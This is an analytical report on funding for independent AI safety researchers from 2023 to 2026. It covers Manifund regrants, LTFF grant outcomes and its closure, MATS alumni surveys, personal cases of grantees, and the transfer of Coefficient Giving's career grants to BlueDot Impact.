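Manifund's favourite example of a regrant is its funding of Timaeus, a research organisation that began as a six-month project. Jesse Hoogland and his collaborators wanted to study developmental interpretability, the idea that researchers can understand a neural network better by watching how structures form inside it during training. In August 2023, four regrantors gave them $143,200 in total. Hubinger, who gave the most, had mentored Hoogland at MATS and so knew more about him than most grantmakers could have learned from an application.

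The team then received about $455,000 through SFF and Lightspeed. Hoogland said the regrant let them start months earlier and that having public backers probably helped them raise the later money. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a review written shortly after he joined Manifund, Richardson (2025) thought Timaeus would probably have found other funding anyway. If so, the regrant mainly brought the work forward by a few months, which still matters to people with no salary in the meantime.

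Rob Long's grant was much smaller. Long, an expert on whether AI systems might be conscious, had ideas for experiments and contacts at AI companies in October 2023, but he was unsure whether to ask the companies for a desk and access to their models. Becker paid him $7,200 for five weeks of research, a rate of about $75,000 a year, so that he didn't have to spend the time applying for jobs. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, Becker wrote that Long would not otherwise have asked for funding.

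A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which studies the welfare of AI systems. It has raised more than $2 million and assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 before its release. Long called the grant "absolutely clutch", though five weeks of pay can't explain everything that followed. His reputation might have helped him find the money elsewhere, but an ordinary fund could easily have taken more than five weeks to answer him.

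Manifund's other examples include $2,500 for Neuronpedia, a website that researchers use to look inside language models, and $25,000 for Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher. Regrantors also gave about $38,000 to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology that then ran on $35,000 a year. Manifund admits that the $335,000 for Apollo Research is a less impressive example, because Apollo had already raised $2 million.

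### Did the Timaeus money grow 53-fold?

In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) used this to estimate what the 2023 regrants would be worth if Timaeus had been a company and its donors had owned shares.

Manifund credited Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million. It divided this by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023, which gives a 53-fold increase. At that rate, the $143,000 from regrantors would be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund counted as its total regranting budget to date.

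The calculation compares one year's fundraising with another's and does not measure what Timaeus discovered or whether its work made AI safer. Coefficient Giving's decision may be some evidence of quality, since its staff presumably looked closely at the team, but a grant is also money for future work, not the price of something the early donors could sell.

The result depends heavily on the 20% figure, which Manifund considered conservative because roughly half of Resolution's founders came from Timaeus and half from the UK's AI Security Institute. But Resolution might have received nearly as much without Timaeus, in which case the right figure would be much lower. Below about 14%, the regrants would no longer cover Manifund's budget.

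Manifund also assumed that Timaeus would have sold the same share of itself each year. Its calculation leaves out dilution, which normally shrinks early investors' stakes when a company sells new shares. If Timaeus had sold new shares amounting to 20% of the company in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the 2023 investors would have kept 80% of their stake each time, or about 51% of their original stake after three years.

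| Credit to Timaeus | Manifund's method | With new shares each year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.9 million | $1.0 million |
| 20% | $7.6 million | $3.9 million |
| 50% | $19.1 million | $9.8 million |

With Manifund's own 20%, the stake would then be worth $3.9 million, a gain of about 27 times but less than the regranting budget.

Manifund also picked Timaeus as an example in hindsight. It asked Claude, an AI model, to rank its past regrants, and took its six main successes from the top eight. This is a reasonable way to find good stories but a poor way to judge the programme, because nearly any funder with 201 projects would have a few to be proud of. Manifund would reply that one huge success can make up for many failures, as in venture capital. That is fair in principle, but it makes the argument depend almost entirely on the estimate for Timaeus. A better test would follow every project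 from 2023 and compare them with similar projects that regrantors had turned down.

Judging grants by how much money recipients later raise is especially unfair to independent researchers. Someone who spends six months on a useful paper and then takes a job at a laboratory raises no more money, so their grant would score zero on this measure.

### The regrants that fitted badly

Richardson chose three regrants that he thought had used the programme less well, though he said he had low confidence in his opinions. One was Leopold Aschenbrenner's $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research organisation, for a new test of AI capabilities. Epoch kept the details confidential and already had large funders, and Richardson worried that such tests help companies make AI more capable. Another was Dan Hendrycks's $250,000 to a publication run by the Center for AI Safety, which he directs. Richardson liked the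 publication but thought that donors who wanted to support Hendrycks's organisation could give to it directly.

The third grant was Adam Gleave's $100,000 to SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk. Richardson was concerned that SaferAI's leaders were inexperienced for an organisation growing so fast. Gleave still supported the grant, partly because SaferAI couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money and so had fewer funders to ask. Hendrycks also disputed the criticism of his grant, because the publication had been running for only a couple of weeks.

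Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, added that these weren't necessarily bad grants. He noted that each of the three was a large grant to an established organisation from a single, extremely busy regrantor. He complained that these organisations could have raised the money in other ways. Because none of the three grants went to an individual, the review doesn't show how often stipends to individuals failed to produce results.

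### What this meant for an applicant

Manifund was the fastest of the three funders once a regrantor had said yes. In 2023 it expected to take less than two weeks after the first conversation, and by 2025 it could pay within a week of a recommendation when necessary. In the comments under *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, a grantee who had waited nine months for another funder's promised money praised how promptly Manifund paid. But finding an interested regrantor could take much longer, and Manifund did not promise an answer to people who only posted a proposal. By contrast, the LTFF's median response time of 29 days in 2022 and early 2023 included the time it took to find someone to read the application.

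The odds are harder to compare. Lightspeed made 95 awards, and over 200 people asked to be in both its fast and full evaluations, so fewer than half of all applicants can have succeeded. Manifund's open call drew 150 projects in 2023, and the site funded 54 grants of all kinds that year. If all 54 had come through the open call, the success rate would have been 36%. It was probably much lower, because Becker guessed that regrantors had found most of the funded projects outside the site. An unknown researcher might have done better at the LTFF, even in its bad year when it accepted 19% of applications, because its managers had to consider every application.

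Neither programme was designed to fund the same person for years. Lightspeed never held another round where grantees could apply for renewal. Manifund did, but Hubinger, its most active large regrantor in 2023, made no grants from the 2025 budget. A researcher he had supported would have had to persuade another regrantor to fund them.

Lightspeed, the LTFF and Manifund also all depended partly on Tallinn's money. He paid for most of Lightspeed and gave heavily to the LTFF through SFF, and Manifund funded its smaller regrantors in 2023 mainly from its own SFF grant. A researcher who applied to all three could get three separate opinions, but if Tallinn had given less that year, all three would have had less to spend.

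## What happened to people who lived on these grants

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) published much more about whom it paid than about what happened to them afterwards. In 2023 a reader asked how many people with grants to learn alignment were doing useful work in the field several years later. The LTFF replied that it had nothing public on this. Its informal checks suggested that these grants often helped people into useful work quickly, and it hoped to share firmer results within a few months. It also said it had made such grants for only one or two years, but the reader then pointed out a $10,000 grant to Orpheus Lummis from early 2019.

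The best evidence comes from an outsider's follow-up of early LTFF grants and from surveys of people who had been through the MATS training programme. None of it measured income or stress. The only evidence on those is personal accounts, most of them written by people who stayed in the field.

### Follow-ups and surveys

For *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) searched the internet for the results of 23 grants that the LTFF made in its November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. He left out five others because he had a possible conflict of interest. The grants covered many kinds of work, including videos about AI safety and a community centre in Moscow.

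| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. If the six projects with unknown outcomes all succeeded, the rate would be 74%. Sempere gave a success rate of 30% to 40%, which is closer to the share of money that went to successful projects than to the share of grants that succeeded. He first took a lack of visible results as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of these grantees, he learned that a few had produced unpublished or hard-to-find work.

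*Review of past grants* has the same problem. It discusses a $100,000 EA Funds grant from July 2022 for a video game about the difficulty of building an AI system that lets people switch it off. Almost two years later, the review's author could find no mention of the game online, but an internet search can't show what the developer did with the money.

Sempere judged whether projects succeeded, which they can do even when the people running them struggle. He rated the Moscow centre as successful as expected because a $50,000 grant had kept it open until it could support itself, but its main organiser had meanwhile felt somewhat burnt out.

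MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes in early to mid-2024, after the FTX collapse and the LTFF's shortage, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or the related field of AI control, and another 29%, about 21 people, were doing alignment research independently. So independent research was still common among people who had trained for the field, even after a year in which the LTFF rejected most applicants.

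The response rate leaves a lot of room for error. About 157 people must have been eligible, and around 56 of them are known to have been working on alignment. The share of alumni who stayed in the field could be anywhere from 36%, if everyone who didn't reply had left, to 90%, if they had all stayed.

MATS also published some alumni comments. One person, who had spent years applying for safety jobs that fitted their constraints, found short-term grants "too stressful for me now that I've tried it." Another called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome." MATS didn't report how many others felt the same way.

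In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed its alumni again and got 123 replies, of which it analysed 106 by cohort. Its percentages imply that about 33 of the 43 alumni from older cohorts (4.0 to 6.1) had received funding after the programme, compared with 16 of the 63 from newer ones. The older alumni had had more time to get a grant, and MATS counted a blank answer as no funding, so the difference probably doesn't mean that money had become scarcer. MATS warned that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply.

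The 2025 figures on employers are not reliable enough to use. MATS's summary says 50% to 80% or more of respondents work at AI safety organisations, but its table shows 83% to 100% for each cohort. The table also lists everyone in the newest cohort as working at a leading AI laboratory.

### Richard Möhn

Richard Möhn, who posts as rmoehn, had a bachelor's degree in computer science and lived in Kagoshima, in southern Japan. In 2016 he spent a year as a research student there. He then supported himself with part-time work and wrote software that he hoped would persuade alignment organisations to hire him, but none did.

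Paul Christiano, an established alignment researcher, then paid for nine months of Möhn's work between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn had settled on $5,000 a month, about three-quarters of the LTFF's median rate in 2022. He had to pay his own social insurance from this, take time off to do his accounts and taxes, and save for months without funding. The nine months fell within about a year, so he seems to have gone roughly three months without this money, though he doesn't say whether he was waiting for it.

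Christiano did not continue the funding, and Möhn thought his own results hadn't been good enough to persuade him to. The LTFF and the EA Foundation Fund then turned him down. AI Safety Camp, a programme where newcomers do research in teams, accepted him for its 2020 camp in Toronto and chose his proposal for one of the teams. But he couldn't find money to live on during the camp, which ran from March to May. He knew of no alignment organisation that would hire him remotely, and he wanted to stay in Kagoshima for family reasons. In March 2020 he announced that he was leaving the field.

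Möhn blamed himself rather than his funders. He wrote that he had wasted time and hadn't built strong enough relationships with people who could have vouched for him. He thought his biggest strategic mistake was trying to produce results and get hired from the beginning. If he had spent 2016 to 2018 learning the basics of machine learning, he could have produced results much faster once he had funding. He later added that doing projects early might have been fine if he had stuck to one area instead of starting from scratch each time.

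Möhn's is the clearest documented case of someone choosing work to get quick results, but his short grant was only partly responsible. He had started doing so years earlier, when he was looking for a job. The grant left him little time to correct the mistake, because he was still studying the basics while he needed results to show the next funder.

He also left while the LTFF was growing, more than two years before FTX collapsed. A researcher could lose their income even when no fund was in trouble.

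Möhn later seems to have returned to the field in a supporting role, which a list of alignment researchers wouldn't show. Later in 2020 he began coordinating applications for the next AI Safety Camp, and rmoehn's LessWrong profile now mentions projects "we're sponsoring" through Ashgro, which handles grant money for small projects, including Robert Miles's LTFF grant.

### Joseph Bloom

Joseph Bloom had been an independent researcher for six months when he received $25,000 through Manifund in July 2023, enough for another six. That was about $4,200 a month, less than Möhn had lived on. Bloom may have had more, because a private donor, Dylan Mavrides, gave his project $25,000 at around that time, but it is unclear whether this was the same money.

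Bloom had planned to study trajectory models, which learn from records of what an agent saw and did. In a Manifund update covering four months, he wrote that his work had gone more slowly than expected and that some of it might be redundant. He had published a post about changing a model's behaviour by altering how it represented its goal, and co-authored another about changing how language models spell. He had then switched to sparse autoencoders, which Logan Smith had also worked on.

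Bloom's best-known work came from the change of direction, though a funder deciding on a renewal at that point might reasonably have hesitated. He released SAE Lens, a library for working with sparse autoencoders, and worked with Google DeepMind on Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma models. He now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

The grant helped Bloom because nobody held him to his original plan. Dropping trajectory models would have been harder under a contract that paid only for agreed milestones. But Möhn regretted changing direction, so flexibility doesn't guarantee a good result. Bloom stayed within interpretability and could reuse what he had learned, while Möhn moved between areas.

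Bloom is also not a typical grantee, since he was one of the successes Manifund picked out in hindsight. His case shows that six months of income can lead to a research career, but not how often that happens.

### Waiting for an answer in 2023

JJ Hepburn ran AI Safety Support, a small organisation that helped people enter the field. By July 2022 it had received $200,000 each from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the FTX Future Fund and $25,000 from EA Funds, according to the EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*. It applied to the LTFF for more and ran out of money before it got an answer. Hepburn (2023) announced in *Shutting down AI Safety Support* that it was closing indefinitely.

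A few weeks earlier, Hepburn had talked to a donor who could have paid for a whole year. The donor hesitated mainly because the LTFF still hadn't decided, and assumed that its managers had found a problem. A few days after announcing the closure, Hepburn learned that the LTFF was simply short of money, and would already have rejected his application if it had been below the normal bar. If he had known sooner, he could have told the donor and perhaps saved the organisation.

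Hepburn said he was burnt out as well as out of money. By then a grant wouldn't have helped, because he no longer wanted to be in charge when the organisation next needed funding. He had lost sleep over the wait and worried about how soon he could follow up again without seeming pushy to the person deciding whether he kept his job. He was waiting for money to fund an organisation, not a personal stipend, but someone waiting for a stipend is in much the same position.

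When AI Safety Support closed, independent researchers also lost the free health coaching and help with administering grants that it had offered them. People living on stipends have no employer to sponsor a visa, and one commenter had hoped AI Safety Support would eventually sponsor work visas in the UK. They said that losing this possibility might affect their decision to move there.

In the comments under *Lies and disrespect from the EA Infrastructure Fund*, several other applicants described waiting for money. One had waited four months for the LTFF, which hadn't answered their emails, and knew a couple of people with similar problems. Another knew of two applications from 2023 that EA Funds had approved after severe delays. A third, whose grant came late, found the experience fairly stressful but thought the staff were overworked and dealing with a difficult legal situation. This person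 considered a wait of a few months reasonable but objected that the application form had suggested a much shorter one.

The post came from Igor, a psychotherapist who had applied to the LTFF's sister fund to offer free therapy to people in effective altruism. He asked for a decision by 24 November and stopped taking new clients, because he couldn't ethically drop them later if the grant came through. In March he was still waiting for a final answer. Caleb Parikh apologised for the poor communication but disputed parts of Igor's account. He said the fund had rejected the original proposal in January and was checking whether it could legally pay for a different version.

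Parikh also gave figures for all of EA Funds. Among people who had applied in the previous 90 days, the median wait was 20 days and the mean was 25. These figures exclude anyone who had waited longer than 90 days, the sort of applicant who was complaining. Applicants who filled in feedback forms had rated the process 4.67 out of 5 overall and 4.58 for speed, but Parikh didn't know what share of applicants had done so.

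People who had just received a grant may have been more willing to fill in a feedback form, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to join an angry discussion. Both groups could be right about their own experience. Parikh thought that a few very long delays made the process much worse for grantees in general, and that missed emails and misunderstandings caused most of the bad experiences.

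Grantees sometimes had to keep waiting after their grants were approved. High Impact Engineers, a group that encourages engineers to work on important problems, had a grant approved in September 2022. Effective Ventures paused EA Funds' payments after FTX collapsed, and the group still hadn't been paid around the end of the year.

### Time spent looking for money

Applying for grants also takes time away from research. The forms were short, but applicants remained uncertain about their funding long after filling them in. After the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) closed its agent foundations team, abramdemski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of work for a little over a month. He had spent much of his research time that year on discussions about the team's future, then on grant applications and looking for jobs. He still had no funding, but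 for his "sanity & happiness" he was mostly taking a break from worrying about it and returning to research.

Abram Demski lost a job rather than a grant, but his case shows that an established researcher could end up searching for money in the same way as a newcomer.

Gabriel Mukobi received $40,680 from the LTFF to pay for nine months of a master's degree at Stanford. He told the fund that the grant had let him study and do research instead of taking part-time jobs, according to Zhang and colleagues. He graduated in March rather than June, so he didn't need all the money. The LTFF's managers had expected a master's degree to be easier on him than independent research, because universities offer more social support and better safeguards for mental health.

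Housing is harder to document. Neither Möhn nor Hepburn mentions trouble paying rent. MATS provides housing and food, and one participant said it had been amazing to work for two months without having to think about either. Someone who continues independently afterwards has to arrange both again, perhaps in an expensive city and without a regular salary to show a landlord.

### Where people went

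Some grantees went to AI laboratories. Linchuan Zhang believed that Anthropic had hired several of the independent researchers whose sparse autoencoder work the LTFF had supported, though he didn't name them. Others started organisations, including Rob Long, who started Eleos AI. Jessica Rumbelow, an interpretability researcher, founded the company Leap Laboratories, according to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Jessica Rumbelow*.

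Others went to universities. Mukobi applied to six PhD programmes and got into four. Among the MATS alumni surveyed in 2024, one had gone back to a PhD at Imperial College London with an idea from MATS, and another was about to pause a PhD to join Anthropic. A third had an academic research job outside alignment and thought about alignment in their spare time. Hepburn, like Möhn, moved into support work with his next project, Ashgro.

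These examples show the range of outcomes but not how common each was. The 2024 survey has the clearest denominator, but even it combines jobs at laboratories, nonprofits and universities, and it doesn't show who had lived on grants before finding a job.

### Shocks or better jobs?

Many of these people would probably have moved into jobs even if funding had stayed steady. Apollo Research had eight people when it launched in May 2023 and has since grown to around forty. In the 2024 survey, 54% of MATS alumni had got past the first round of interviews for a job, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. Bloom's move to AISI also looks more like taking a good opportunity than escaping a funding crisis.

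The funding shocks better explain some of the departures, or at least their timing. Hepburn had already run out of money when he closed AI Safety Support. The LTFF became much more selective in 2023, so some people must have lost a stipend they would have received a year earlier. They may have taken jobs because jobs were available, but they might not have looked if their grants had continued.

Growth in jobs also helped some people much more than others. A researcher with published work could apply to Anthropic or AISI, while someone who had spent six months learning the basics had less work to show. Competition is still severe, with about 2,200 applicants for roughly 120 places in MATS's summer 2026 programme, and a place doesn't guarantee a job. New organisations in San Francisco or London might have made little difference to people who couldn't relocate, like Möhn.

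The LTFF's managers could partly separate these explanations by comparing applicants who narrowly passed in July 2023 with those who got similar scores in August but failed because the bar had risen. The two groups should have been otherwise similar and faced almost the same job market. If many more of the August group had left alignment by 2026, that would suggest that losing a grant had pushed them out. Only the fund has the scores, though, and there might be too few applicants in each group for a clear answer.

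### Who is missing from the record

Manifund's account of its best grants and MATS's surveys both make it easier to find people who did well than people who didn't. Funders also have decent reasons not to publish the less successful cases. The LTFF let grantees opt out of public reports, and Sempere kept most of his individual assessments private because a bad review could upset or harm someone who had taken a reasonable risk.

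After AI Safety Support closed, several people told Hepburn about their experiences with funders. Some had received grants more than once but found applying so unpleasant that they didn't try again, and they left their projects or the field. They would not appear in any count of rejected applicants. Hepburn also knew someone who had worked for a year on a grant and then been refused a second one, which he compared to being fired by a manager you had never met.

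These are second-hand reports from someone who had reason to be angry with funders, and people with good experiences had less reason to contact him, so we can't tell from them how many researchers left this way. But the researchers involved were unlikely to publish their own accounts. At least one had drafted a post about what happened but didn't feel comfortable publishing it.

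## Open Philanthropy's career grants and their transfer to BlueDot Impact

In 2023, Open Philanthropy took no applications for direct AI safety research, but individuals could still apply for money to change careers. This funding began as the "early-career funding program", which was running by early 2020, when Cecil Abungu, who had focused on constitutional law, got a grant to move into AI governance research. According to Open Philanthropy's *Career development and transition funding*, the organisation later opened the programme to people at any stage of their careers. It also merged in a separate scholarship for biosecurity (preventing dangerous outbreaks of disease).

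Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and is now looking for more donors. The career programme kept its name and nearly all its terms.

### What the career grants covered

Anyone in any country could apply, whether they already worked on reducing catastrophic risks or only wanted to. The programme paid for degrees, postdocs, online courses, professional certificates, unpaid internships, independent study, and time to explore careers and apply for jobs. Open Philanthropy was most interested in people who wanted to work on risks from AI or biology.

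Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* lists the kinds of people the programme was meant for. A software engineer might study for three months to get information security certificates. A management consultant might spend three months exploring ways to use their skills and applying for jobs. A recent physics PhD might spend six months on a self-taught machine learning course and some interpretability projects. Apart from degrees, the longest example is a one-year sabbatical for a professor.

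Applicants wrote a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, half the original limit, and attached a short budget and a CV. The staff aimed to review proposals within six weeks, and people in a hurry could ask for a faster answer.

Neither version of the programme's page gives a typical grant size. Open Philanthropy published a total for people who had lost FTX money, but not the number of recipients, so the average can't be calculated. At the Long-Term Future Fund's (LTFF) median rate for 2022, the examples lasting three to six months would cost $20,000 to $40,000, though Open Philanthropy may have paid quite different rates.

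The programme was meant for people who couldn't find enough money elsewhere, or whose other funding came with serious restrictions, such as a heavy teaching load. Coefficient Giving later also asked recipients to report any other income during the grant, and reserved the right to change the grant's amount or length in response. This makes sense for a funder that wants to pay only for what would otherwise not happen, but it made it harder to combine several small grants into a longer period of funding, because winning a second grant could reduce the first.

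### Starting researchers, but not sustaining them

A career grant could easily turn someone into an independent alignment researcher. The physics PhD in the example would spend six months working alone on interpretability, which is close to what the LTFF paid many newcomers to do. Funding to continue would be harder to get, because applicants had to explain how the money would help them start or change careers, and Coefficient Giving described the activities it covered as "one-off". A physicist who wanted another six months on the same project would no longer be making a transition.

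The terms didn't forbid a second grant, but they didn't describe a way to renew the first. Abungu received two grants, each for a new stage of his career. The first paid for about a year of reading and research, split between two research groups, and the second, in late 2021, supported a PhD at Cambridge on law and AI.

Coefficient Giving featured three other recipients. Alexandra Souly left a software job at Microsoft, took a master's degree in machine learning and now works at the UK's AI Security Institute. Robi Rahman spent four months on part-time study and internships, and later joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bryce Cai planned to work through introductory research projects on his own for three to six months, but switched to an internship at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, which then hired him. He thought his move would have taken several months longer without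 the grant.

Coefficient Giving chose these four examples, so they suggest what it considered a good result but don't show how often the grants worked. All four people ended up at an organisation or a university, and the programme's design depended on such places having room for them. Someone who finished six months of study without finding a job had used up the grant for starting out and needed a different funder to pay for the research.

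### The transfer in September 2026

In May 2026 Coefficient Giving began assessing applications together with BlueDot Impact, which was founded in 2022 to run AI safety courses and had started making its own career grants. Coefficient Giving kept the final decision and said the arrangement would last "the next several weeks". On 4 September it closed its programme to applicants and handed it to BlueDot with a grant to support it, according to Manifund.

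Neither organisation seems to have published its reasons for the transfer. Coefficient Giving didn't mention it in its regular updates on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its update announcing a new managing director, appointed at the end of October, still advertised funding for career development and transition, although the programme had closed.

Saving staff time is a plausible motive for the transfer. Coefficient Giving planned to allocate $1 billion to catastrophic risks in 2026. To spend 1% of that on career grants of $40,000 each, its staff would have had to approve 250 grants and also read the applications they rejected. It had also used intermediaries elsewhere, giving about $13 million to 28 organisations that help people move into high-impact careers.

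BlueDot's motive is easier to guess, because it had already argued for this kind of grant. *The Bridge*, BlueDot Impact's early plan for its career grants, claimed that the field's biggest bottleneck was getting the right people "to go all-in", rather than ideas or funding. Applicants whom the LTFF rejected in 2023 would probably have disagreed with the claim about funding.

### What BlueDot offers

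BlueDot Impact's first grants were small. Its *Rapid Small Grants for the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* told participants to expect $50 to $100 for a first experiment and up to $500 once they had promising results. BlueDot didn't pay for their time. Its *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* covers the first 77 grants, which averaged about $650 and mostly paid for computing power and access to AI models.

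The Rapid Grants that grew out of this now go up to $20,000 and can cover living costs. According to BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants*, the application takes about 15 minutes and a decision takes about five days on average. BlueDot pays the money as a lump sum after some checks. People can apply for work they have already started, so an established independent researcher is eligible. At the LTFF's old median rate, the maximum grant would last three months. BlueDot warns that its course participants and other active members of the field are more likely to succeed.

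Career Transition Grants generally start at $20,000 and go up to $200,000, with decisions taking 12 days on average. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* asks for evidence that the applicant is already moving into the field, such as research or writing, and for milestones and a simple budget. BlueDot interviews some applicants. The terms differ from Coefficient Giving's in ways that matter to particular people:

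| | Coefficient Giving's programme | BlueDot's Career Transition Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a decision | Six weeks (target) | 12 days (average) |
| Master's degrees and PhDs | Covered | Generally not covered |
| Part-time transitions | Funded at least one | Not covered |
| Where applicants can live | Any country | BlueDot can't send money to 23 countries and territories |
| Other sources of money | Meant for people without enough of their own funding | Applicants needn't show the move is impossible without a grant |

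The 23 places include China and India, so the transfer shut out people in two very large countries. BlueDot's terms would also have excluded several of the grants Coefficient Giving was proudest of. Souly's master's and Abungu's PhD would have needed an exception, and Rahman's part-time study would have had to fit within a Rapid Grant. Cai's plan for a few months of full-time projects fits the terms most closely.

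BlueDot's wording, though, is more welcoming to independent researchers than Coefficient Giving's, which mentioned independent study but not independent research as a career. BlueDot says a recipient might use the grant to move into a job or to "establish a sustained independent contribution". It also expects plans to change, and asks for weekly updates and regular check-ins. Some researchers would find this oversight intrusive, but others might welcome it, since many described working alone as lonely or hard to do productively.

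The grant still lasts for an agreed period, and BlueDot does not mention renewal. Someone who becomes an independent researcher on a Career Transition Grant therefore has to find other money to continue. They could apply for a Rapid Grant, or for a Seed Grant if they can present the next stage as a new project, but neither would support the same research for years. Seed Grants pay for a project's first 6 to 12 months.

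Recipients who take a full-time job return whatever is left of the grant. A researcher who gets $60,000 for nine months, spends it evenly and is hired after six would give back $20,000. That seems fair, since the salary replaces the grant and BlueDot can use the money for someone else. But the same rule can apply when a recipient's circumstances change in other ways, so treating unspent money as savings is risky.

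### What the average grant hides

By 1 November 2026, BlueDot had paid out $9.15 million in 1,276 grants, according to Manifund, or about $7,200 each. A researcher might read this as roughly one month's income for each person. In fact, most recipients got much less and a small number got far more, as the breakdown in BlueDot Impact's *Grants* from late November makes clear:

| Programme | Grants | Total | Average |
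|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid Grants | 1,359 | $4.3 million | $3,200 |
| Career Transition Grants | 84 | $5.3 million | $63,100 |
| Media Grants | 11 | $803,000 | $73,000 |
| Seed Grants | 19 | $1.5 million | $78,900 |

Career Transition Grants made up 6% of the grants and 45% of the money. At the LTFF's median rate for 2022, the average career grant would support a person for about nine and a half months, and the average Rapid Grant for two weeks. Many Rapid Grants paid for computing, travel or events rather than living costs. The totals also include biosecurity grants. BlueDot doesn't publish how long its career grants last or how many recipients work independently, so independent alignment researchers could have received anything from very little of the $5.3 million to a large part of it.

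Even so, 84 career grants is a lot for a new programme, and nearly all of BlueDot's grantmaking dates from 2026. By comparison, the LTFF's published grants for 2022 include 33 stipends for technical alignment research or training, though BlueDot's count also includes policy and biosecurity grants.

BlueDot made about 125 grants a month in the first ten months of 2026, compared with about 20 a month at the LTFF during 2022 and early 2023. It had around 20 staff by the autumn, most of whom presumably had other work to do, so they can't have spent long on each application. That is reasonable when the typical request is for a few thousand dollars. Career grants get more attention, since BlueDot may interview applicants, contact references or consult an expert. It gives no acceptance rate for either programme, so many of the quick decisions could be rejections. Even a quick rejection helps applicants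 who have rent to pay, because they can start looking elsewhere.

### Whose money it is

BlueDot depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, the funder whose programme it took over. Coefficient Giving gave it $25.6 million in 2025 for three years of general support, and BlueDot's chief executive said in September 2026 that the organisation had raised $71 million in total. If that total includes the grant, Coefficient Giving supplied at least 36% of it.

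The true share is probably higher. Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2023)* records another £300,000 from Open Philanthropy, then worth about $389,000, and mentions earlier support in 2022. The £300,000 barely changes the percentage. The grant that came with the career programme might change it more, but Manifund gives no amount for it. The LTFF had depended on Open Philanthropy to a similar extent before its funding shortage in 2023.

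BlueDot has substantial money from other donors. Spread evenly, the three-year grant comes to about $8.5 million a year. BlueDot gave away more than that in the first ten months of 2026, on top of what it spent on courses and staff, so other donors have probably been covering part of the cost. If Coefficient Giving stopped its support, BlueDot could perhaps keep making career grants on a smaller scale, whereas nobody would have had to continue the old programme if Coefficient Giving had simply closed it.

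But BlueDot already had its other donors and was already making career grants before September. The transfer brought in no new source of money, as far as outsiders can tell, and it left applicants with one fewer organisation to ask. Earlier in the year, someone BlueDot rejected could still have applied to Coefficient Giving, which had its own staff and made its own decisions. Coefficient Giving now refers such applicants back to BlueDot. It still takes general applications for work that fits none of its programmes, but a newcomer asking for six months' living costs would be competing with much larger projects.

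BlueDot has more time to prepare for a change in funding than the people it pays. Its general support from Coefficient Giving should last until about 2028, while someone who got an average career grant in September 2026 would probably need new funding by the following summer.

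## The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund and the funds that followed, 2024 to 2026

Career grants mattered more by 2026 because the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had nearly stopped making grants. Through 2024 it made between 100 and 200 a year. In 2025 it made 20, worth $1,156,340 in total, according to Manifund. That is about $96,000 a month, compared with $488,000 a month in the eleven months to March 2024. The average grant rose to about $58,000, so the number of grants fell faster than their total value. The fund closed in August 2026.

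### Two records of the same grants

EA Funds keeps a public database of the LTFF's grants, and the code of its website also holds the figures for a chart of total payouts. Manifund compared the two on 1 November 2026:

| | Public database | Payout chart |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 grants, $1.16 million | 20 grants, $1.16 million |
| 2026 | 13 grants, $0.69 million | 18 grants, $1.52 million |
| All years | 700 grants, $30.6 million | 823 grants, $35.5 million |

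The records match exactly for 2025, so missing entries are unlikely to explain that year's fall. Over the fund's life, the database is missing about 123 grants worth $4.9 million in total. They average roughly $40,000 each, which was the LTFF's median stipend in 2022. Some probably went to people who asked that their grants not be reported publicly.

The database may be behind for 2026. It stopped at the end of June, and EA Funds did not add seven first-quarter grants until the second half of October. If the chart includes everything in the database, the five extra grants averaged about $166,000, which is large for one person's stipend.

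Neither record gives reasons for the grants. The LTFF's last report with written explanations ends in March 2024, so outsiders can't easily tell how many of the 20 grants in 2025 paid for independent research.

### Why the giving fell

Money had been short in 2023, but the Long-Term Future Fund had about $3.7 million left when it closed, enough for more than three years of grants at the 2025 rate. This suggests that by the end the fund was shorter of managers' time than of money. Some of the balance may have arrived late, so money could still have been tight earlier in 2025.

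Caleb Parikh, the LTFF's last head, explained its closure in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). He wrote that handling many small grants goes much better with dedicated staff, but the LTFF had deliberately relied on part-time grantmakers who spent most of their time running organisations or doing research. He and his colleagues now had other work that they thought would achieve more. Oliver Habryka, for instance, had just started a new funding platform, Lightcone Commons.

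Legal difficulties also took up time, because the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that runs EA Funds, had to make sure that each grant was legal and charitable. This is generally harder when the recipient is an individual, who has no charitable status or organisational accounts. Parikh wrote that a meaningful share of the grants he was most excited about went to individuals or companies, or to work close to politics, and that many of these took disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk for CEA. He gradually found himself limiting what he would consider. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable but no longer wanted to work within it.

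This is awkward for independent researchers, because a stipend is a grant to an individual, but it's unclear how many ordinary stipends were affected. Most of the LTFF's grants were well within what CEA could do, according to Parikh, and EA Funds was working on ways to make the unusual ones easier.

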